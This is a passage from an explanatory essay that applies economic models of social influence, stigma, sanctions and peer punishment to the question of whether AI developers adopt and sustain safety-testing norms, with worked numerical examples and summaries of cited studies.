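If firms expect this period's average choice to equal last period's, a small disturbance is multiplied by the slope each period. The two outer solutions are stable because the slope there is below 1, so disturbances shrink. The middle solution is the tipping share because the slope there is above 1, and a small disturbance grows until adoption nears one of the outer solutions.

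When *β* = 1, *J* = 1.5 and *h* = −0.1, the solutions are *m* = 0.80, 0.21 and −0.89, or adoption shares of about 90, 60 and 5 per cent. This value of *h* means that following the norm costs a firm 0.2 more than it brings in. For the first solution, *h* + *Jm* is −0.1 + 1.2 = 1.1, and tanh(1.1) is 0.80. If firms expect 62 per cent adoption, the next figures are 63, 64 and 65 per cent, and adoption continues up to 90. If they expect 58 per cent, the next figures are 57, 55 and 53, and adoption continues down to 5.

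This example can also be described in terms of thresholds. Ostasiewicz, Tyc and colleagues, in *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions*, show that utility-based models are equivalent to threshold models if all group members influence one another equally. With the figures above, the average firm would be indifferent at 53 per cent adoption, and the random terms spread thresholds around that point with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. About 4 per cent of firms follow the norm even if nobody else does, and about 6 per cent skip it even if everybody else follows. At their densest, thresholds are 1.5 times as closely packed as they would be if spread evenly. This ratio equals *βJ*, so requiring *βJ* to exceed 1 is the same clustering condition as before.

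### Why undoing the cause does not undo the jump

Solving the equation for other values of *h* gives the following adoption shares. A dash means that the equilibrium does not exist.

| Private utility *h* | Low equilibrium | Tipping share | High equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | – | – | 96% |
| +0.20 | 18% | 25% | 96% |
| +0.10 | 10% | 40% | 95% |
| 0 | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| −0.10 | 5% | 60% | 90% |
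| −0.20 | 4% | 75% | 82% |
| −0.25 | 4% | – | – |

An industry might start at *h* = 0 with 93 per cent of firms following the norm. If the norm then becomes steadily more expensive, adoption falls gradually to 90 per cent, then 82, then 79 when *h* is about −0.21. At that point the high equilibrium disappears, and adoption drops to about 4 per cent.

If the cost now returns to its original level, adoption recovers only to 7 per cent. Each firm correctly expects few others to follow the norm. Even at *h* = +0.20, when following the norm is worth 0.4 more to the average firm than skipping it, leaving aside what its rivals do, adoption is 18 per cent. The low equilibrium lasts until *h* reaches about +0.21, where adoption is 21 per cent. Beyond that, adoption jumps to 96 per cent.

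Between the two folds, the same costs are compatible with high or low adoption, and which one prevails depends on the industry's history. This dependence is called hysteresis. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, describes the same effect in a restaurant whose customers prefer it to be full. As the owner raises the price and then lowers it again, the number of diners does not retrace its path.

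The industry can adopt the norm before it becomes profitable. At *h* = 0 the tipping share is 50 per cent. A temporary rule or agreement that made a little more than half the firms follow the norm would let adoption climb to 93 per cent, and the firms would keep following it after the rule or agreement ended. At *h* = −0.25 the same measure would have no lasting effect, because there is no high equilibrium.

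Stronger social influence makes a norm more durable and, once lost, harder to restore. With *β* still at 1, the folds move from about ±0.06 when *J* is 1.2 to about ±0.53 when *J* is 2.

The level of adoption gives little warning of a collapse, since four firms in five still follow the norm just before it happens. The speed of recovery from small disturbances is more informative. A small dip below the high equilibrium shrinks by nearly half each period at *h* = −0.1, but by only about 13 per cent at *h* = −0.2. Bouchaud shows that systems close to an instability generally recover more slowly in this way, and also fluctuate more when disturbed. Measuring either effect would take a long series of adoption figures, which most industries do not keep for their safety practices.

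Hysteresis in the data would not prove that firms influence one another, because inertia alone could produce it. Ostasiewicz and colleagues include inertia in their general model, so that a firm's last choice affects its next one. A firm may keep a testing team it already has even when the cost would have deterred it from hiring one. If many firms do this, adoption will stay high after costs rise and, once it has dropped, stay low after they fall back, even if no firm pays attention to the others. The hockey players who kept their helmets on after the rule ended may simply have been used to them.

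### Which equilibrium the firms would prefer

When there are two stable equilibria, Brock and Durlauf prove that participants expect a higher payoff in the one where most of them make the choice with the higher private utility. At *h* = −0.1, that is the equilibrium where 5 per cent of firms follow the norm. Before the random term, a firm that follows the norm in the high equilibrium gets −0.1 in private utility and 1.2 in social utility, a total of 1.1. A firm that skips it in the low equilibrium gets 0.1 and 1.34, a total of 1.44.

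The result depends on assuming that belonging to a careless majority is as rewarding as belonging to a careful one, which is doubtful for a safety norm. Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007), in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, use a model in which only adopters receive a social benefit, and find the opposite: no firm is worse off in the high equilibrium, and some are better off. Firms that follow the norm in both equilibria earn more when more of the others follow. Firms that follow only in the high equilibrium do so because they gain from it, and firms that skip in both get zero each time.

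The two models can still produce identical behaviour, because a firm's choice depends only on the difference between its payoffs from following and skipping the norm. Raising both payoffs equally does not change that choice, so adoption figures alone cannot show which equilibrium firms would prefer.

An industry's shared reputation could work this way, since it benefits careful and careless firms alike. Suppose reputation adds a payoff to the worked example that grows in proportion to adoption, whether or not the firm itself follows the norm. The high equilibrium becomes the better one for firms if this payoff rises by more than about 0.34 per firm between no adoption and full adoption. That is small compared with the effect of social influence, which raises a firm's gain from following the norm by 6 over the same range. None of these comparisons includes the public, who would suffer much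 of the harm from an accident.

### Fixed differences between firms

Brock and Durlauf's random terms represent passing influences, so a firm that follows the norm this year may skip it next year. Gordon and colleagues instead give each participant a fixed private preference. They describe customers who decide whether to buy a product at price *P*. Customer *i* values the product at *H*ᵢ plus *J* times the share of people who buy it, *η*, and buys if *H*ᵢ + *Jη* is greater than *P*. For a safety norm, *P* would be the common cost of following it and *H*ᵢ the firm's private benefit. Adoption is self-consistent when

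*η* = the share of firms for which *H*ᵢ − *P* + *Jη* > 0

Physicists call this a random-field model, after a model of magnets in which a different fixed field acts on each atom.

Gordon and colleagues list conditions under which fixed and changing preferences give the same overall adoption. The two preference distributions must match, people must respond repeatedly to the adoption they last observed, and the group must be infinitely large. Even then, the equilibria differ in who follows the norm. At 90 per cent adoption with fixed preferences, the same tenth of firms skip the safety practice every year. With changing preferences, every firm skips it about one year in ten. A regulator could deal with the first industry by focusing on those firms, but this would not work in the second.

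Their main result concerns how much social influence is needed for several equilibria to exist. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of private preferences, and let *f* be the peak height of their distribution after rescaling it to a standard deviation of 1. There can be two stable equilibria only if *J*/*σ* is greater than 1/*f*, which is about 2.2 for the logistic distribution and 2.5 for the normal distribution. For example, if firms' private costs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million, there could be two stable equilibria only if a firm gained at least $25 million more from following the norm when every other firm followed it than when none did. Even that would not be enough if the norm were so cheap or so expensive that most firms would make the same choice regardless of what others did.

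(*J* has a different meaning in the two models. In Brock and Durlauf's, going from no adoption to full adoption raises the gain from following by 4*J*, which is 6 in the worked example. The standard deviation of the random difference is about 1.8. The ratio is 3.3, comfortably above 2.2.)

### What survives a different distribution of costs

The logistic distribution simplifies the algebra, but there is no particular reason to expect firms' costs to follow it. Gordon and colleagues show that the main conclusions hold for any smooth distribution with a single peak. Below the critical strength of influence, adoption changes gradually with cost. Above it, there is a range of costs with two stable equilibria and an unstable one between them, and adoption jumps at either end of the range. This range widens as influence increases.

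In general, the jumps also become large soon after they become possible. Just above the critical strength, the distance between the adoption levels at the two folds grows with the square root of the excess strength. In the logistic case, the folds are already at 35 and 65 per cent adoption when *βJ* is 10 per cent above its critical value.

The exact percentages depend on the distribution, and so does the symmetry of the worked example, in which the two folds were equally far from zero. A distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails has a lower critical value, so several equilibria are more likely in an industry where most firms are alike and a few are very different.

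The number of equilibria can also change if the distribution of thresholds has more than one peak. Suppose half the firms in an industry are large companies with thresholds close to 25 per cent, and the other half are startups with thresholds close to 75 per cent. Adoption could settle near zero, near 50 per cent with only the large companies adopting, or near 100 per cent. There would be two tipping shares, and a campaign that got the industry past only the lower one would stall near 50 per cent. Ostasiewicz and colleagues construct an example with five equilibria by changing the form of social influence instead.

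### Unequal influence

All these models assume that every firm gives equal weight to every other. Granovetter relaxed this assumption in 1978. In one of his examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a bystander has a threshold of 50 per cent. The bystander has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting. If friends count twice as much as strangers, the bystander in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120 people, or 52.5 per cent, and joins in. A firm that watches its closest competitor more than the rest of the industry could likewise cross its threshold earlier or hold out for longer.

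The effect of friendships on the whole group depends on how stable the original outcome was. Granovetter reports simulations that added friendships at random to his two crowds. The crowd with the missing threshold still rarely produced more than five or ten rioters. In the other crowd, where everyone would have rioted without the friendships, a single rioter was the most common result for most of the friendship patterns tested.

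Local influence can also keep an industry divided. Ostasiewicz and colleagues mention computer models of opinion in which people respond more to those close to them, and clusters of minority opinion survive indefinitely. If AI developers in one country mostly watched one another, they could all follow a norm while those in another country all skipped it. The overall adoption share might then stay near a level that is unstable in Brock and Durlauf's equation.

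### Expectations and time

The condition *m* = tanh(*βh* + *βJm*) requires firms to predict one another's behaviour correctly on average, but it does not specify how they come to do so. They may learn from past adoption. If this learning is slow, with only a tenth of firms reconsidering their choice each year, adoption takes longer to change, but the equilibria and the tipping share stay the same.

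Firms that look ahead could jump to a higher level of adoption in a way that firms extrapolating from last year could not. In the worked example, 90 per cent adoption is self-consistent even when current adoption is 5 per cent. If something convinced all the firms at once that 90 per cent would adopt the norm next year, 90 per cent would adopt it, without adoption first having to climb past 60 per cent.

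Bouchaud argues that economists too often treat the existence of an equilibrium as evidence that people will reach it. A group may remain in a poor equilibrium for a very long time, or costs may change again before it settles. An industry with low adoption may therefore be in a low equilibrium or on its way to a high one. Bouchaud also admits that such models offer plausible explanations but have not yet made a precise prediction that data clearly confirm.

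### Half-measures and smaller groups

The choice between following and skipping a norm is often less sharp than in the models, since a firm can, for example, test for a week instead of a month. If firms adjust the amount of testing smoothly, and each adds less than a day for every extra day that its rivals add on average, there is only one equilibrium and no tipping share. Jumps are more plausible for practices that a firm either adopts or doesn't, such as admitting an embedded evaluator, though even then the firm can restrict what the evaluator sees. Gordon and colleagues cite related work by Borghesi and Bouchaud that extends the model to more than two options, so a choice among several levels does not by itself rule out tipping.

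Assuming a very large group lets chance variation average out. Granovetter shows how much chance can matter even among 100 people. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, more than a third will contain nobody willing to start a riot. About half will end with at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

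In Granovetter's model, chance determines who is in the crowd, but each person then acts strictly according to a threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested what happens when people sometimes act against their thresholds. They simulated groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the point at which Granovetter had found the jump in participation. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation, and the rest stalled. When people could also drop out and made the "wrong" choice about 3 per cent of the time, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 rounds.

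Occasional mistakes made the result more predictable because they let adoption continue past gaps in the thresholds. If nobody in a group has a threshold of 1, someone with a threshold of 5 may mistakenly join early and restart the process. Macy and Evtushenko found that such mistakes could also start a movement in groups with too few willing instigators. Similarly, a single firm that adopts a norm for its own reasons could carry adoption past a gap among an industry's lowest thresholds. But the gain in predictability depended on group size, and groups of 10, which is closer to the number of leading AI developers, remained almost as unpredictable as before.

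## Stigma that weakens as violations become common

Brock and Durlauf's model takes the influence of other firms as given. One source of that influence is stigma, the loss of standing a firm suffers when others see it break the norm. Unlike a fine, stigma does not require anyone to decide to impose it. Customers, staff or journalists only have to think less of the firm, and they are more likely to do so when very few other firms behave the same way.

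Suppose following the norm costs each firm *c*, and a firm that breaks it loses standing worth *s* times *x*, the share of firms that have adopted the norm. This loss exceeds the saving from breaking the norm once *x* is above *c*/*s*, so firms then do better by following it. If *c* is 3 and *s* is 10, the tipping share is 30 per cent.

Economists first built such models to explain customs that seem to go against people's interests. *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence* (Akerlof, 1980) found that such a custom can persist if people who disobey it lose reputation, and that these models naturally have several equilibria. Akerlof's example was paying a "fair" wage even when unemployed people would work for less. *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 1999) models a norm of living off one's own work that people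 feel more strongly the more others follow it. Their earlier paper *Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting* (1996) shows that, with such a norm, gradual changes in outside conditions can produce sudden changes in behaviour.

In Akerlof's model, the penalty jumps at a certain size of violation. In *The Theory of Social Custom* (1984), Romer criticised this feature and showed that customs can also persist when the penalty grows smoothly with the size of the violation. This matters for firms because they can often shorten a test without skipping it.

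Firms also differ in how much they care about their standing. *A Social Custom Model of Collective Action* (Naylor, 1989) shows that either everyone or no one ends up adopting if people are identical, but adoption can settle in between if they differ enough. For example, suppose *s* is spread evenly across firms from 0 to 20, keeping the average at 10. With a cost of 3, adoption settles at 82 per cent once it passes a tipping point of 18 per cent. The norm is easier to establish than among identical firms, because the firms that care most about their standing join early. It is also easier to lose, because the high equilibrium disappears when the cost passes 5, whereas identical firms would sustain full adoption up to a cost of 10.

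Following Akerlof, Naylor also separates people who believe in the custom from those who don't. Believers feel guilty about breaking it whatever others do. If more people follow the custom than believe in it, belief spreads. Adoption can then settle anywhere within certain ranges, and a group can stay at the lower end of a range even though a higher level would also be stable.

### Violators with nothing left to lose

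A firm's loss of standing can outlast the violation by years. *Stigma and Social Control* (Blume, 2001) models this with tax cheats and drunk drivers in mind, but the model can also describe firms. Opportunities to profit from a violation arrive at random. If a firm takes one, others detect the violation with probability *q*. A detected firm becomes "tagged" and may also pay a penalty. Stigma harms a tagged firm in every period until the tag wears off, which also happens at random. The harm is greater when more of the other firms are untagged.

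In this model, an untagged firm weighs the immediate gain from a violation against the stigma it can expect for as long as a tag lasts. Blume proves that violations are more common when people care less about the future, so stigma may do little to restrain a startup that expects to run out of money within a year.

A firm already tagged as a violator has no more standing to lose, so it commits any violation whose profit exceeds the expected formal penalty, including those it would have avoided before it was tagged.

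In one of Blume's examples, each firm has a 0.15 chance per period of an opportunity to violate the norm. Others detect 60 per cent of violations, and a firm they catch is tagged for 10 periods on average. One opportunity in ten is so profitable that no firm resists it. About 8 per cent of firms are tagged at any time if stigma deters untagged firms from taking the other opportunities, and about 45 per cent if it doesn't. Both situations can sustain themselves because stigma deters untagged firms only when their share of all firms is above a threshold, which lies between 75 and 80 per cent.

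More detection makes a violation riskier, but it also increases the number of tagged firms. If detection rises from 60 to 100 per cent while stigma still deters untagged firms from all but the irresistible opportunities, the tagged share rises from 8 to 13 per cent by Blume's equations. If formal penalties are also negligible, the share of all opportunities that firms take rises from 17 to 22 per cent, because more firms are already tagged and stigma no longer deters them.

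The extra tags can also weaken the stigma. Suppose a tagged firm loses 10 per period while fewer than a tenth of firms are tagged, and 5 per period otherwise. When the chance of detection was 60 per cent, a violator's expected loss from stigma was 6 per period. Now that detection is certain and more firms are tagged, the loss is 5, so violating has become more attractive to untagged firms too. This happens only if stigma falls steeply as tags spread. If it shrank in proportion to the untagged share, the loss from a tag would drop only from 10 to about 9.5, and better detection would still increase the expected loss from a violation. In Blume's plotted example, more detection deters violations over most of the range and encourages them only when detection is already very likely.

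Long-lasting stigma can backfire for the same reasons. The following table applies Blume's equations to tags of different lengths. It assumes 60 per cent detection and that, whatever the tag's length, untagged firms take only the irresistible opportunities.

| Average length of a tag, in periods | Firms tagged at any time | Opportunities taken, all firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 8% | 17% |
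| 100 | 47% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 91% |

The top row is probably too favourable, because a tag that lasts one period may not deter anyone. The bottom two rows probably are too, because stigma would be weak with so many firms tagged. Blume proves that violations approach their maximum, the level without any stigma, when tags are either extremely short or extremely long. Stigma therefore works best when tags last for some intermediate length of time.

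The result for long tags depends on some violations being too profitable for any stigma to deter. If untagged firms never violated, no firm would become tagged, and the threat of permanent stigma would do no harm. Among AI developers, competitive pressure or mistakes will probably produce some violations, so a developer that has lost its reputation needs a way to earn it back. Blume makes a similar point about American laws that bar people with old convictions from certain jobs.

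### What a violation reveals

Blume assumes that stigma shrinks as violators become more common. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, instead derive the size of stigma from what people can infer about each other. In their model, people differ in how much they care about the public good. Others can't observe this directly, so they judge each person by whether they comply, and each person gets the average reputation of everyone who made the same choice.

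As compliance spreads, complying becomes less of an honour because the newcomers care less than the people who complied before them. Not complying also becomes more of a disgrace, because the people who still hold out are those who care least. Wider compliance gives people more reason to comply (making compliance a strategic complement) only if the disgrace grows faster than the honour fades.

Suppose each firm's concern for safety, *v*, lies between 0 and 1, and firms comply if *v* is above a cutoff, *t*. If *v* is spread evenly across firms, its average is (1 + *t*)/2 among compliers and *t*/2 among violators. The reputational gain from complying is the difference between these averages, which is 1/2 whatever the cutoff. There is therefore no complementarity, because a firm's gain from complying does not depend on how many others comply.

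If careful firms are more common than careless ones, with density 2*v*, violators average 2*t*/3 and compliers average (2/3)(1 + *t* + *t*²)/(1 + *t*). The gain is the difference between these averages, (2/3)/(1 + *t*), which rises as the cutoff falls and more firms comply. If careless firms are more common, with density 2(1 − *v*), the gain is (2/3)/(2 − *t*), which falls as more firms comply.

| Share of firms complying | Gain, even spread | Gain, mostly careful firms | Gain, mostly careless firms |
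|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

As in the earlier models, a tipping point also requires this pull to be strong compared with the differences between firms. Suppose that, in the industry of mostly careful firms, complying costs 1.85 and a firm weighs its reputation three times as heavily as its own concern for safety. It complies if *v* + 2/(1 + *t*) is at least 1.85. Adoption can then settle at 64 per cent or 100 per cent, with a tipping share of 94 per cent. Stigma can hold this industry at full adoption, but a few conspicuous violators would start a decline to 64 per cent.

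Bénabou and Tirole consider a single-peaked distribution the most realistic. Reputational pressure is then typically weakest when complying and violating are both common, because neither reveals much about a firm. Pressure is stronger when nearly everyone complies, because only the worst firms hold out, and when hardly anyone complies, because only the best firms do. In the *c*/*s* model, by contrast, pressure grows steadily with adoption. The single-peaked case suggests that stigma is better at preserving a widespread norm than at spreading a new one. Developers that volunteer early for embedded evaluation may gain standing, but their rivals lose little by declining, and volunteering becomes less of a distinction as more developers do it.

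Bénabou and Tirole find that outside incentives should generally be strongest at intermediate levels of compliance, where social pressure is weakest. They add that if a regulator knows more than firms do about how many of them comply, firms may take a heavy fine as a sign that violations are common, which makes violating less shameful.

Tax evasion in Britain offers some evidence that stigma weakens as violations become common. Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) studied local councils, where about 97 per cent of people paid their local tax before the government replaced it with an unpopular poll tax in 1990. Evasion then rose to about 15 per cent. The government abandoned the poll tax after three years, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009, and councils where it had risen most remained less compliant for years. A weakened norm would explain this. *Social Norms and Welfare State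 Dynamics* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 2002) shows that a temporary shock can have persistent effects if a norm adjusts slowly. But people who had learned to evade one tax may also have kept the habit. In either case, the gradual fall in evasion suggests a slow return to one equilibrium rather than a jump to another.

### Who does the stigmatising

A firm loses standing only if someone notices the violation and can act on it. Business customers rarely see which tests a developer skipped, and those who do can leave only if they have another developer to switch to. Blume remarks that shunning drunk drivers costs society little, whereas a custom of not hiring anyone who parks illegally could be enormously expensive. Similarly, a customer can easily avoid one careless developer, but avoiding all the leading developers would mean doing without their technology. Stigma among customers may therefore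 weaken as violations spread, even if their opinion of violators stays the same.

Staff can more easily see a skipped test, and they can leave or speak out. Outside researchers can often tell a serious evaluation from a token one if the developer publishes enough detail. Journalists can tell a wider audience what both groups know.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes three cases in which press coverage changed a technology company's behaviour. Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from disparaging the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses. The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to private Siri recordings, and Apple apologised and began asking users for permission. Google improved its AI search summaries after one recommended putting glue on pizza. These cases show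 that bad publicity can get large companies to fix a specific, embarrassing problem, but not whether it can sustain a costly practice such as months of testing, or whether it does less damage when rivals do the same thing.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also built a model in which the media are the only check on developers. Safe development costs more, and developers earn money only when users adopt their products. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, pay for reliable reporting or follow free reporting that is no better than a coin toss. Higher-earning strategies spread among both users and developers.

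In one version, a developer earns 0.4 from each adoption, and safety costs 0.2. Users gain 0.4 from a safe product and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one. Reliable reporting costs them 0.05 and is right 90 per cent of the time. Among users who follow it, a safe developer sells to 90 per cent and an unsafe one to 10 per cent, a difference worth 0.32 per user. All other users treat safe and unsafe developers alike. Safety therefore covers its cost only if at least 62.5 per cent of users (0.2/0.32) follow the reliable reporting.

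With the same payoffs, users do best to rely on media reports only when between about 30 and 88 per cent of developers are safe. Below that range, they do best to avoid AI altogether, and above it, to trust every developer and save the cost of the reporting. Media pressure therefore weakens when violations become very common, as in Blume's model, and also when they become rare.

In the simulations, the industry went through cycles when half of the developers were safe at the start. Reliable reporting made developers safer, users stopped checking, unsafe developers took advantage of them, and users returned to reliable reporting. When only 45 per cent of developers were safe at the start, safe development and adoption both died out.

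Correia da Fonseca and colleagues identify four conditions under which the media fail to keep developers safe:

- The reporting is too inaccurate.
- Reliable reporting costs users too much, more than about 0.35 in their main example.
- Safety costs developers too much, more than about 0.25 in the same example.
- Too many developers and users start out unsafe or distrustful.

Of about 1.2 million starting mixtures of strategies tested, 38.6 per cent ended in collapse. In smaller simulated populations, where individuals occasionally changed strategy at random, the industry could recover even when it started with no safe developers and no willing users.

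The model covers only harm to the person using the product. Users have a selfish reason to avoid a chatbot that gives them bad medical advice, but much less reason to avoid one that helps somebody else build a weapon. The model also assumes that reliable reporting is always available at a price. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Media and responsible AI governance* and let commentators decide whether investigating is worth the cost. They conclude that good governance depends partly on managing the costs and rewards of high-quality commentary.

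### When the careful firm is the one that suffers

Stigma can also fall on those who take precautions. Blume retells an example from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. When Western motorcycle helmets began reaching the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, the government disliked the foreign fashion, and newspapers mocked helmeted riders as "white heads". By the early 1960s, riders wore helmets only at night. After Soviet factories began making helmets, the campaign turned against people who imported them, and more riders wore helmets.

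An AI developer could face something similar if it publishes alarming test results, which show both that it tests for dangerous behaviour and that its model exhibits some. Customers may notice only the danger when few developers publish, and may assume that a rival's model is safe because the rival has published nothing. Once most developers publish, a rival's silence looks more like a sign that it has something to hide or did not test.

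This raises the tipping share. Suppose a developer that publishes loses standing worth *k* times the share of developers that don't, in addition to the cost *c*. Publishing is then better only if adoption is above (*c* + *k*)/(*s* + *k*). With *c* at 3 and *s* at 10 as before, a *k* of 5 raises the tipping share from 30 to 53 per cent, and a *k* of 10 raises it to 65. Naylor analyses the case in which *k* equals *s* and shows that the tipping share is then always above one half.

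Misleading coverage could have a similar effect in the media model. If journalists mistook candour for carelessness and labelled safe developers unsafe 40 per cent of the time instead of 10, the advantage of being safe would fall from 0.32 to 0.20 per user, which would barely cover the cost of safety even if every user followed the reliable reporting.

For AI developers, this is still an argument, and none of these models measures the effect. The Soviet campaign shows that people may give up a precaution when it attracts ridicule, but a government organised the ridicule, and the riders were not competing for customers. The nuclear plant owners who pressed for a settlement after Three Mile Island are a closer parallel because they evidently feared that disclosure would damage their reputation, but their fear does not show that customers or journalists treat a candid company worse than a silent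 one.

If AI developers do face such a penalty, publishing their results at the same time would reduce it, because no developer would be disclosing bad results while its rivals disclosed nothing. Their tests would need to be comparable, however, or the developer that searched hardest for dangerous behaviour could still look the most dangerous.

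## Sanctions by peers, trade bodies and states

A sanction, unlike stigma, is a deliberate penalty, such as a fine, expulsion from a trade association or a rival's refusal to share data. Whoever imposes it usually has to give something up to do so.

### What a fixed penalty does to adoption

The simplest sanction imposes the same penalty on every violator, however many there are. In Brock and Durlauf's model, this affects firms' choices in the same way as lowering the cost of following the norm. In the worked example, following the norm cost the average firm 0.2 more than it brought in, and adoption could settle at 5 or 90 per cent. A penalty of 0.2 would offset that difference but raise adoption only from 5 per cent to 7. The low equilibrium disappears only when the penalty exceeds about 0.62, and adoption then climbs to 96 per cent.

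If the state later abolishes the penalty, adoption slips to 90 per cent and stays there. A temporary penalty that lasts long enough can therefore achieve what a smaller permanent one cannot. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 and firms expect each year's adoption to match the previous year's. Adoption rises from 5 per cent to 11, 15, 18, 21 and 25 in the first five years, then reaches 50 in the ninth and 65 in the tenth. The tipping share without the penalty is 60 per cent, so adoption would fall back to 5 per cent if the state abolished the penalty after nine years, but would continue to 90 if it did so after ten. A penalty of 1.8 would need to last only three years.

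The effect of most penalties depends on how many firms are violating the norm, because firms weigh a fine by their chance of paying it. If inspectors can catch five violators a year, each violator has a 50 per cent chance of being caught when there are 10 of them and about a 5 per cent chance when there are 95. Enforcement is then weakest in the low equilibrium, where few firms follow the norm and the state needs enforcement most.

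### Who pays for punishing

Penalties that rivals impose have a similar weakness. If the penalty grows in proportion to the share of firms that follow the norm, it would have to reach about 4.1 at full adoption to remove the low equilibrium in the same example. This is more than six times the fixed penalty, because few firms can impose it at 5 per cent adoption.

A firm that stops dealing with a violator loses business, and one that reports a rival may face retaliation. Each firm would therefore prefer to leave punishment to the others, a problem known as second-order free-riding.

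The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his simulations and ran them for much longer in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty players each have a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. When a player has an opportunity to break the norm, it knows how likely each of the others is to see the violation, and it goes ahead if its boldness exceeds that probability. The violator gains 3 points and every other player loses 1. Each player who sees the violation punishes it with a probability equal to their own vengefulness. Each punishment takes 9 points from the violator and 2 from the punisher. After four rounds, the most successful players leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional random changes.

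Axelrod ran this simulation five times, for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. Players who punish violations tend to score less than those who let them pass, so vengefulness dies out, and bolder players then score more.

Axelrod next added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Anyone who notices a player ignoring a violation can punish that player with a loss of 9 points, but loses 2 points in doing so. The norm became established in all five of his runs, and he argued that metanorms can prevent violations if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

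In Galan and Izquierdo's longer runs, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the end. It weakened because it had made violations rare. A violation puts a player 4 points ahead of the others. If everyone punishes, a violator seen by all 19 other players loses 171 points and each punisher loses 2, so a violator can expect to gain on the others only when the chance of being seen is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. Hardly anyone sees the few violations that remain, so a player who sees one and does not punish it is unlikely to be caught. Vengefulness declines, and violations return. Vengefulness can also decline by chance during periods without violations, when it has no effect on anyone's score.

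The result depends heavily on the payoffs. A violation earns 3 points, but a player who never punishes can lose up to 3,078 in a single round. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the points a non-punisher loses and the points the punisher gives up to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. When the reward for a violation was raised from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because more frequent violations kept exposing players who failed to punish. The norm survives in these runs only because the same trait governs punishing violators and punishing non-punishers. If the two were separate, players could follow the norm and leave the enforcement to others.

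When a trade body has its own inspectors, enforcement doesn't depend on one firm's willingness to confront another, because members pay dues whether or not anyone has broken the norm recently. Members still have to vote for the budget and support expelling a fellow member.

### Punishment in an AI race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds peer punishment to the two-developer race in which unsafe work is faster but risks a setback. A punishing developer always works safely. If its rival has just worked unsafely, it slows the rival down but loses some speed itself. It might slow the rival by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate.

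When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the dilemma zone, in which safety would give developers higher payoffs but tends to lose, covers setback probabilities from 0.33 to 0.78. If punishment slows both developers by the same amount, *k*, the model's payoffs imply that punishers tend to win against unsafe developers when the probability of a setback is above roughly 1 − 1/(3*s* − 2*k*), where *s* is the relative speed of unsafe work. This threshold falls to 0.67 when *k* is 0.75, and to 0.33 when *k* is 1.5, which stops both developers completely.

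In a race, punishment can help even if it hurts the punisher as much as the offender, because developers gain from unsafe work mainly by winning the prize, and neither can win if both have stopped. In ordinary social dilemmas, as Han and colleagues note, punishment promotes cooperation only when it hurts the punisher little compared with the offender.

Safe developers that never punish still leave the safety norm vulnerable. They earn the same as punishers when everyone is safe, so imitation does not preserve the willingness to punish. If that willingness fades, unsafe developers can take over until punishers displace them, and the cycle repeats.

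Punishment can also do damage. If the probability of a setback is only 0.1, two unsafe developers earn about 35 per cent more than two safe ones, so forcing both to be safe makes them worse off. This happens when punishing slows the punisher only a little but slows its rival enough for the punisher to overtake it. For example, a penalty of 1 cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. A punisher whose own speed falls from 1 to 0.7 still wins the race, while one that gives up all its speed stops. The most efficient penalties are therefore the ones that suppress low-risk work, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

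Welfare here means only developers' earnings, as in the race without punishment. If accidents also hurt the public, it would be worth slowing down some of the fast work that counts as beneficial in the model.

Rewards avoid this suppression of low-risk work. Han and colleagues modelled a developer that gives up some of its own speed to help a safe rival go faster, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. Safe developers that accepted help without returning it always did better than the helpers, so helpers stayed rare. In the dilemma zone, punishment generally reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did, except when help slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient far more. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong penalties for products known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft models.

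### Penalties only for broken promises

Over-regulation arises in the race because the penalty falls on all unsafe work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead lets two developers choose whether to be subject to the penalty. Before the race, each can offer to commit to safe work, and the agreement holds only if both accept. The penalty, which slows a developer down, can then be applied only to one that commits and works unsafely anyway.

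The arrangement depends on how committed developers respond when another developer refuses to commit. The most important type keeps its agreements and punishes developers that break theirs, but it works unsafely when the other developer won't commit, so a developer that refuses gains no head start over it.

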